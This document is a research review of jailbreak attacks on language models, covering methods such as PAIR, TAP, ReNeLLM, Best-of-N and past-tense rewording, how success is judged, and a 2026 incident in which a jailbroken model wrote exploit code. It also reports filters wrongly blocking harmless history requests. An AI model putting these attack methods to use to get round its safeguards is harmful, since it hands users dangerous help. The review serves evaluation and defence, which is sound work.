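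Training also made random variation less successful but did not stop it. Hughes and colleagues tested circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. The protected Llama model still gave harmful answers to 52% of requests within 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% for an unprotected one.

A separate check can catch harmful requests that the model itself would answer. Ding and colleagues used GPT-4 as a filter by asking it to classify ReNeLLM's prompts as harmful or harmless. This reduced the attack's success by 89.4%, although GPT-4 had answered most such prompts when it received them as ordinary requests. GPT-4 could evidently recognise the harm when asked to judge it. GPT-3.5 was a poor filter, reducing the attack's success by only 17.7%, and OpenAI's moderation tool of the time caught none of the 368 prompts they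 tested on it.

Filters have improved since. When Xin and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as a filter, it flagged 97% of ReNeLLM's prompts to GPT-4 Turbo, but also 14% of harmless requests. Filters in the study wrongly flagged requests for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved and for a poem about the Holocaust. Past-tense jailbreaks work when a model treats questions about history as harmless, but a filter that distrusts those questions will block history students too.

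### How newer models fare

Newer models generally resist these attacks better, though the improvement is uneven. Huang and colleagues tried 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were lower on newer models. Some attacks also did much worse than their inventors had reported, often because rewording had changed what the prompt asked for. The model then answered, but the answer didn't serve the original purpose.

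OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were a partial exception. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense questions succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, but the answers tended to be less specific than those from earlier models, so the rates overstate the harm. OpenAI had put a filter in front of these models, which blocked 78% of the plain requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 630 questions about crimes and up to ten attacks, including past-tense rewording, and found o1 and o3-mini the most robust of the GPT models tested.

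In Xu and colleagues' comparison of ten models released between 2023 and 2025, random variation succeeded on 42.5% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on less than 5% of requests to the newer o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These rates are not comparable with those of Hughes and colleagues, because Xu and colleagues allowed far fewer attempts. Their attacks on Llama 3 8B used an average of about 29,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per request, too few for 10,000 prompts.

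Nested prompts remained much more effective. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate of the 13 attacks, 66.6%. It succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68.5% to o1-mini, 27.0% to Gemini 2.0 Flash and none to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. The last result is odd, since another attack in the study succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max 73% of the time. Qwen's developers may have trained the model against this published attack, in which case the result would be weak evidence of how it handles other kinds of nesting.

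In *ADVERSA* (2026), an AI attacker held five conversations with each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, and in three of those its first message was enough because of how it framed the request. Fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models or estimate a success rate, but they show that framing alone could still work on leading models in early 2026.

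### Why products should worry about this family most

Putting a question in the past tense or asking for a story takes no expertise, and people often do both with no intent to attack a model. People writing in a second language misspell words and switch languages mid-sentence. Novelists put requests inside fictional scenes as part of their work. A user who doesn't know why a request was refused will often rephrase it, as if it had been misunderstood.

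Penalising accounts for unusual spelling or for questions about historical crimes would mostly affect language learners and students. But if the product did nothing, a few of those messages would get answers the company never meant to give, sometimes to people who didn't know they were asking for something restricted.

Usage limits help against only some of these attacks. Best-of-N leaves hundreds or thousands of nearly identical messages in an account's records, and a limit on requests would stop most such attacks early. A limit would not stop a past-tense question that works on the first attempt, as more than half did on GPT-4o.

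Checking the answer makes more sense in principle than checking the request, since dangerous instructions are equally dangerous however the user asked for them. But nesting can disguise the answer too. Li and colleagues ran GPT-4's DeepInception answers through two automatic detectors from that period. OpenAI's detector rated all of them safe, and Meta's LlamaGuard rated 96.9% safe, including all the answers that GPT-4, used as a judge, had scored as most harmful.

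## Iterative refinement and the number of queries an attack needs

After a refusal, Best-of-N, the random-variation attack, tries another random change without using the refusal to choose it. In iterative refinement, one language model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The first model then uses the answer and the score to write its next prompt.

A program runs the whole loop, so the attack takes little human effort, and researchers usually report how many queries it needs as well as how often it succeeds. Query counts are easy to misread, and they are a poor measure of how hard the best-defended products are to attack. Testers of those products now often count hours of expert work instead.

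### PAIR and the cost of failures

The best-known system of this kind is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (October 2023). The figures here come from the paper's July 2024 revision. Developers have long since replaced all seven models that PAIR attacked.

The researchers used 100 harmful requests. For each one, the attacking model started 30 lines of attack and wrote up to three prompts in each, so the target received at most 90 queries per request. The program stopped as soon as the judge counted an answer as a success. The first two columns of figures below are the researchers' own, and the third adds the queries used on failed requests.

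| Target model | Requests on which PAIR succeeded | Queries per success | Queries per jailbreak, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | none | no success in 9,000 queries |

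The average of 23.7 queries for GPT-4 covers only the 48 requests on which the attack worked. The other 52 used up their full 90 queries each, which comes to 4,680 queries with nothing to show for them. Adding the 1,138 queries spent on the successes gives 5,818 queries for 48 jailbreaks, or about 121 each. In general, if an attack succeeds on a share $s$ of requests, uses $q$ queries on average when it succeeds, and gives up after $B$ queries, the cost of a jailbreak is

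$$q + B\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

The usual figure is misleading for Claude Instant because it leaves out queries used on failed requests. At 13.7 queries per success, the model looks easier to break than GPT-4, but the attack succeeded on only three requests and used 8,730 queries on the rest. The totals for the most resistant models are rough because they depend on so few successes. One success more or fewer on Llama 2 would change the total to about 1,800 or 3,000 queries per jailbreak, respectively.

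Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG, a white-box method that searches for gibberish strings. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56% of requests for Vicuna and 2% for Llama 2. Counting failures, it needed roughly 457,000 queries per jailbreak on Vicuna, about 20,000 times as many as PAIR. However, GCG runs its queries on the attacker's own copy of a model, where no company sees them, whereas each query PAIR sends to a closed model is a message that the company receives and can log.

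An attacker can also reduce the number of queries to the target by first developing prompts on another model. Of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, or about four GPT-4 queries per jailbreak. None worked on Claude 2. When an attack needs few queries to the target, the attacker may therefore have done most of the refinement on another model.

PAIR also refines less than its name suggests. Each line of attack had only three prompts, so the attacking model could revise its first idea just twice. Chao and colleagues found this arrangement effective, so a good part of PAIR's success probably came from its 30 fresh starts.

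### Searching a tree of prompts

Later in 2023, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues extended PAIR in *Tree of Attacks*. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) writes several variations of a prompt in each round. A second model discards those that look unlikely to work before they are sent to the target, and only the best-scoring prompts carry over to the next round.

TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 37.7. These averages include failed requests, so they can't be compared with the 23.7 queries in the PAIR paper. Dividing each average by the method's success rate gives 32 queries per jailbreak for TAP and 63 for PAIR.

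That 63 is about half the 121 calculated from Chao and colleagues' figures for the same attack. Both papers call the target model GPT-4, but the two teams used different requests and judges, and either difference could account for much of the gap. A query count therefore depends on the test nearly as much as a success rate does.

Mehrotra and colleagues then removed parts of TAP to find out what each one contributed. When it wrote only one variation at a time, its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When it stopped discarding weak prompts, its success rate stayed within 12 points of the full system's, but it sent the target nearly twice as many queries. Discarding weak prompts kept them out of the target's logs, but the attacker still had to write and assess them, and a count of queries leaves out that work.

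### Why repeated attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^N$, assumes that every attempt is independent and equally likely to work. ReNeLLM, the system that nests rewritten requests, offers a good test of that assumption. A single prompt succeeded on GPT-4 58.9% of the time, so six prompts should succeed on

$$1-(1-0.589)^6 \approx 99.5\%$$

of requests. Ding and colleagues found 96.0%. The difference looks small until one counts the requests that GPT-4 never answered. The formula predicts that two or three of the 520 requests would survive all six attempts, and in fact about 21 did.

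The likely reason, as with Best-of-N, is that some requests are harder than others. Suppose a prompt has an 84% chance of success on half the requests and a 34% chance on the other half. The average is 59%, almost exactly ReNeLLM's rate, but six attempts would succeed on only 95.9% of requests, because some of the hard ones would still fail after six. Real requests surely don't divide so neatly, but for the same average, any spread in difficulty lowers the success rate over repeated attempts.

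Someone who knew only the 96.0% and assumed independence would also get the single-prompt success rate wrong, calculating 42% when the true rate is 58.9%. To find out what a persistent user could get from its model, a company has to measure repeated attempts at the same requests, because it can't calculate this from an average refusal rate.

The formula fits iterative refinement even less well, because each attempt builds on the last. If the attacking model learns from refusals, its chance of success should rise with each attempt. Tests on recent models suggest that any such improvement is too small to offset the growing share of hard requests among those that have not yet succeeded.

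### The same attacks on models from 2026

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested TAP and PAIR on recent Anthropic models with a set of 7,826 harmful requests. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Franco ran PAIR on only part of the set and did not run it on Fable 5.1. It succeeded on 7.7% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 4.7% to Fable 5.

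These rates are far below the 48% and 90% that PAIR and TAP achieved on GPT-4, but some of the drop comes from stricter judging. As in the earlier studies, a single model scored the answers during each attack. Five models from five companies then reviewed every answer it flagged, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed.

The review upheld only 15.5% of the Opus 4.8 answers that PAIR's own scorer had flagged as successful. PAIR's success rate after the review was 7.7% of requests, which means that the scorer had counted a success on about 49%. Without the review, PAIR would have seemed as effective against Opus 4.8 as it had been against GPT-4 two years earlier.

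An attack that stops at the first answer flagged as harmful will also stop if the judge flags a harmless answer by mistake, and every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make that mistake. High success rates from long automated attacks therefore deserve distrust unless someone has rechecked the answers. The review also could not correct the opposite error, because it did not include harmful answers that the first scorer had missed.

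Fable 5's advantage over the other two models came mostly from answering less often. In the part of the study that all three models shared, it returned an answer to 56.1% of prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that got an answer, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Withholding an answer still protects people, but a model that answers less often may also turn away more legitimate users, which the study did not measure. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1's slightly worse result may reflect a better attacker.

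About half of TAP's successes came in the first of its three rounds (247 of 477 for Fable 5 and 364 of 670 for Fable 5.1). The counts by round don't quite match the study's confirmed totals, but the pattern is clear. If every request to Fable 5 had kept the same chance of success in each round, 247 successes in the first round would have led to about 718 by the end of the third. The actual total of 477 suggests that a small group of requests was vulnerable from the start and that most of the others resisted throughout. ReNeLLM's results were similarly uneven.

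So extending an automated attack of this kind helps less and less. This may not hold for a stronger attacking model, or for a skilled person who changes approach after a failure.

### Counting expert hours

PAIR and TAP search for a prompt that works on one request. Testers of leading products usually look for a universal jailbreak, which takes more work to find but can be reused on other requests. If a tester spends six hours on a technique that covers 100 requests, the average is less than four minutes per request.

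The number of queries is a poor measure of that work, because an expert may think for an hour and send one prompt, or have a program send thousands. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers using the second approach at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. After a model refused a dangerous request, their algorithm sent it thousands of automated prompts until the model answered. The Institute reports its own results in hours of expert time.

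The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for it on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

This is real progress, but the first system only required the expert to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new technique. Much of the increase may therefore come from fixing known weaknesses, which is worth doing because most people who try to misuse a model are not experts. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

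Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads the Institute's red team (the testers who play the attacker), attributed the gains to investment in engineering. The Institute's data supports this, because general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models withstood attacks. The Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, including the one that took seven hours.

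In its April 2026 safety report for GPT-5.5, OpenAI disclosed that the Institute had needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cybersecurity requests. The jailbreak worked on every such request that OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the Institute couldn't check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The difference between six hours and seven doesn't show that safeguards got weaker, since the model and the type of misuse were both different.

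Three months later the Institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. A real attacker would probably need much longer, because the testers had information that an outsider would lack, including the exact wording of the rules, the reasoning of the model that checks answers, and immediate notice of how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

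Attacks could also take fewer expert hours as more of the work is automated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Computer time and money

Developers also run automated searches for jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tested the best one it found on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, so the jailbreak had hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, and after further repairs, 0%.

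The zero applies only to that one attack. The Institute's testers kept finding other attacks within hours, so even a very large automated search had evidently left weaknesses that skilled people with inside information could find.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

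GPT-5.6 looks very secure in FAR.AI's test and much less so in the Institute's, but the results are compatible. FAR.AI mostly recombined known techniques, in about 1,500 combinations according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, and deliberately did not set the hardest possible test. It also tested the model after launch, when OpenAI had already fixed the weaknesses the Institute reported. The $14,000 is best read as the cost of breaking the model with fairly standard tools. It is a poor guide to what a determined expert would need, and FAR.AI itself found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models.

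GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how many hours a jailbreak takes. Comparable figures from the Institute may become scarcer. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that month that the Institute would not get access to the two companies' new models for testing. A few days later the Institute published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, but it covered attacks the model carried out without permission in simulations, not the effort needed to jailbreak it.

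## How the success and the severity of a jailbreak are judged

People set the standard for what counts as a successful jailbreak, but they can't read every response when an attack uses thousands of prompts. Most studies therefore rely on automatic judges, such as another language model or a program that looks for refusal phrases.

Chao and colleagues, who developed the PAIR attack, compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of human labellers. GPT-4 agreed with that vote on 88% of the answers. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 47% of the jailbreaks. The researchers still chose Llama Guard for their main experiments, because it rarely mistook a harmless answer for a jailbreak and other teams could run it themselves. PAIR stops when the judge reports a success, so every jailbreak that Llama Guard missed made the attack use more queries. The researchers probably counted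 some requests as failures even though the target had answered them.

### Misses and false alarms

Which kind of error matters more depends on how often the attack really works. If $t$ is the true success rate, $u$ the share of real jailbreaks that the judge misses, and $v$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the study will report a success rate of

$$t(1-u) + (1-t)v$$

Suppose an attack works on 60% of requests. A judge that misses 47% of jailbreaks and never flags a harmless answer will report a 32% success rate. Suppose instead that the attack works on 1% of requests, and the judge catches every jailbreak but also flags 5% of harmless answers. It will report a success rate of about 6%, and five out of six flagged answers will be harmless.

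A judge that was accurate enough when attacks usually worked can therefore give very misleading results on a model that nearly always refuses. This probably explains why, in Franco's test of Claude Opus 4.8, a panel of models rejected most of the successes that PAIR's own scorer had counted.

### One attack, three scores

PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 in its developers' test, 60% in Mehrotra and colleagues' test, and 33.3% in Ding and colleagues' comparison of PAIR with ReNeLLM. Each group used its own requests, version of GPT-4 and judge.

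Which attack looks stronger can depend on which published figure is used. ReNeLLM scored 58.9% or 71.6% on GPT-4, depending on the judge. Both scores are far above the 33.3% that Ding and colleagues measured for PAIR, but Mehrotra and colleagues measured 60% for PAIR, which would put ReNeLLM slightly behind with one judge and about 12 points ahead with the other. Comparisons within a single study are safer because both attacks face the same requests, though researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's.

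### Grading the answer instead of counting refusals

Some judging errors come from asking the wrong question. If the judge only checks whether the model refused, an answer that agrees eagerly and then provides nothing useful will count as a jailbreak. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) called such results empty jailbreaks, and in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* they proposed a graded score. A judge model decides whether the target refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. With both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

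$$(1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An eager but vague answer gets a low score. Many published attacks did poorly on this measure: the model complied, but its answer was worse than the one it would give to an ordinary harmless request.

The graded score is a clear improvement on counting refusals, but its average is harder to interpret. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were excellent and half useless, or that all of them were mediocre, and an attacker would much prefer the first. A judge without expert knowledge may also fail to notice that a convincing answer is wrong.

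### A benchmark that withheld its scores

For its first jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems, graded each system's answers to a set of harmful prompts. It then applied known jailbreak techniques to the same prompts and graded the new answers on the same scale. MLCommons calls the difference between the two sets of grades the "Resilience Gap". Comparing the grades avoids blaming an attack for answers that the system would have given anyway.

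In February 2026 the consortium set out the method for a successor in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper included no scores for any model, because the consortium didn't yet know how reliable its automatic judges were for each family of attack. A judge that is right 90% of the time overall could still be wrong about most answers to one kind of prompt. The judge's errors would then appear in the benchmark as a weakness in the model. Withholding the scores was the right decision, and the same doubt about judges applies to many studies that published their scores.

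The new method also changes how researchers choose attacks. Famous techniques such as persona prompts tend to dominate informal collections, so a model trained on those techniques can look more robust than it is. Maple and colleagues instead sort prompts by how they manipulate the model and plan to sample from every category. Each prompt must fit exactly one category, whereas Hong and colleagues gave each method every label that applied. Using a single label makes results easier to count and reproduce, but it hides how many prompts combine a persona with a nested task.

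The benchmark covers only single prompts in English, so it leaves out harm that builds up over a conversation and attacks that depend on switching languages.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. It also states how many attempts its scores allow. For chemical and biological weapons, the score is the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons. When scores are this low, a judge's false alarms, even if rare, could account for much of the difference between two models.

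### Whether a jailbroken answer is correct

It is difficult to check whether instructions for a weapon would work, and nobody should want to find out by trying. Researchers therefore use harmless questions with known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions on subjects such as mathematics, jailbroke the models, and marked the answers they got. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy that the model loses:

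$$\frac{\text{accuracy without safeguards} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy without safeguards}}$$

"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some attacks had a tax, meaning the share of normal accuracy lost, of almost zero. Others, such as PAIR and TAP, use a language model to rewrite the request and had a tax of more than 90%, probably because the rewriting often changes the question. At that rate, a model that normally got 80% of the questions right would get fewer than 8% right. A judge that looked only for refusals would have counted these wrong answers as successes.

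More recent evidence points the other way. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much more capable Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards, so they represented serious attacks better than jailbreaks from academic papers alone would have. They tested each jailbreak on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology, with ten ways of asking for the answer.

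When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 points). The remaining accuracy matters more to an attacker than the loss, and the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets.

Part of the explanation is that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in some kind of code, which weaker models often failed to read. Jailbreaks that used role-play or false instructions lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but lowered the more capable models' accuracy by only single-digit percentages. Longer and more complicated jailbreaks generally did more damage to the answers.

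The loss was also greater on questions that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a smaller group of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40%. This suggests performance may drop more on long tasks, though not always, since OpenAI's jailbroken GPT-5.6 lost little of its ability on cybersecurity tasks.

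The most worrying result was for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under it, and on three models it got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers. Most of the other jailbreaks almost never got past the classifiers, however accurate the answers would have been, so the average accuracy loss across all 28 jailbreaks doesn't measure how dangerous they were in practice.

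Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic and tested only its models. For each jailbreak, they reported the best result from ten ways of asking, and no single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. They could identify the best result because they had the correct answers. A real attacker would not have those answers and would probably get somewhat worse results.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. None of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested needed a language model to write it, which excludes attacks like PAIR and TAP, the ones with the largest losses in 2025. Those attacks may still spoil many of the answers they obtain. But a developer cannot assume that an attacker will choose one of them, and Zhu and colleagues are right that the argument that a model is safe to release should not depend on jailbreaks making it less capable.

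### The jailbreak that took a model offline

An accurate answer may do little damage if the attacker could have got it elsewhere. In June 2026, a disagreement over this point took one of the most capable public models offline for almost three weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

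The US government learned of the report and applied export controls to both models on June 12. The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The administration argued that the jailbreak was a serious weakness reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis the Washington think tank CNAS wrote while Fable 5 was still offline. The Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the first time a US agency had used these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that it had received only verbal evidence.

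The security expert Katie Moussouris said the model had refused one request and then answered a plainer one. If so, the technique was closer to ordinary rephrasing than to an elaborate attack, which weakens the case for calling it a jailbreak. But the safeguard still made a mistake, either by allowing the second request, if the company meant to block that kind of help, or by refusing the first, if it did not.

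Anthropic later tested other models on the same problems. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the jailbreak had unblocked routine defensive work, which the safeguards had blocked only as a precaution.

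This is strong evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave an attacker little that was new. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced, because the report contained only the vulnerabilities that the researchers looked for. A weaker model also has an easier task if it is pointed to the faulty code than if it must search a whole program, and Anthropic did not specify in its post which task it set. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. None of this shows that the finding was wrong, but on June 12 the government had no comparable test.

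Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also produces more false positives in everyday coding. Anthropic says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

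The two sides never published a shared assessment of how serious the jailbreak was. A government that acted on a first report without checking it could shut down a model over a minor flaw, but waiting for the developer's own tests could leave a dangerous weakness open for weeks.

### A scale for cyber jailbreaks

After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale, which it calls Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

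Four criteria determine the severity level. Capability gain is how much more the jailbreak lets attackers do than the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability is how easily someone could obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Other considerations can raise that level but never lower it. A jailbreak that exposes one critical flaw in widely used software might deserve a high rating even if it works on nothing else, and so might a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix quickly.

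CNAS had proposed its own criteria a few days earlier, for use by the government and for any kind of danger.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks: how dangerous the content is, and whether it was already available |
| How widely does the technique work? | Breadth | Universality: one prompt, one subject or several |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
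| How many people can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one skilled team to anyone who reads a published prompt |
| Does it last through longer work? | No separate criterion | Depth: one exchange, a conversation or a long task by an agent |

It is also useful to judge a jailbreak by its depth, meaning how long a task it works for. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but took days to extend it to longer work by an agent. An attacker who needs help with every stage of an operation gains much less from the single-exchange version than from the extended one.

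People will disagree about a jailbreak's breadth until they agree on what "universal" means. FAR.AI's definition covers requests in a single area, whereas CNAS's example of a universal jailbreak worked across unrelated subjects. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the companies' framework should also settle this definition.

Capability gain is the most influential criterion in Anthropic's draft, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is classed as informational and not scored further. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score zero or very little. The finding that led the government to restrict Fable 5 could therefore fall at the bottom of a scale that Anthropic helped to write just afterwards. The criterion is still defensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is less urgent than one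 that does. But the rule against lowering a score offers little protection if the developer can set capability gain to zero at the start.

CNAS's proposal deals with this better. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, and test it on models from several companies. Anthropic made essentially the same comparison in June, but the agencies would have no product of their own at stake.

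### A baseline that moves

The draft measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain.

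New AI models also change the baseline. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor, and report that the same attacks failed on Anthropic's own protected models. If attackers can get such help from GLM-5.3, a jailbreak of a Claude model with similar abilities gives them less than it would have in June.

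This is a sensible measure of what one more jailbreak adds, but it could do harm as a guide to how well a company should protect its model, because every poorly protected model would make weaknesses in the others look less serious. The draft leaves unclear whether a rival model that attackers can easily jailbreak counts as an existing tool. Grok 4.5 was very cheap to jailbreak in the tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If that makes Grok's abilities available to everyone, a jailbreak that exposes the same abilities in a better-protected model would score close to zero.

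### Borrowing from software security

The draft resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that the safety community can learn from two decades of experience with such systems. The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating. It covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four criteria in the July draft.

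A shared rating would help companies decide which reports to deal with first, but jailbreaks are only partly comparable to software flaws. A software flaw usually behaves the same way each time someone exploits it under the same conditions, whereas Best-of-N Jailbreaking found that a prompt that succeeded once could fail when sent again. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by giving a lower score to techniques that need many retries. Fixes are also less certain, since a developer that blocks one version of a jailbreak may leave similar ones working.

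Developers can't rate jailbreaks that they never learn about. Anthropic opened a public channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 incident. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* contrasts this with the company's much more restricted programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing makes that explanation plausible, but there is also good reason for caution about weapons, because publishing a working technique could help someone build one.

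### Harm to the person using the product

Capability gain and breadth are poor measures of how severe a jailbreak is when it harms the user. Suppose someone persuades a chatbot to play a devoted partner, and the character encourages them to cut off their family. This gives an attacker no new capability, so Anthropic's scale would rate it as informational. Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks and doesn't claim it covers anything else. Even fraud and scams fall outside the cyber classifiers unless they involve malware or something similar, though separate safeguards cover some of these areas.

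The comparison with existing tools is the most problematic because it can understate harm. Anyone can find dangerous diets on the internet, so a chatbot that recommends one adds almost no new information, but the recommendation can still seriously harm a user who has an eating disorder and trusts the chatbot. CNAS's criterion of unlocks has the same weakness, because it gives a low rating to content that people could already get.

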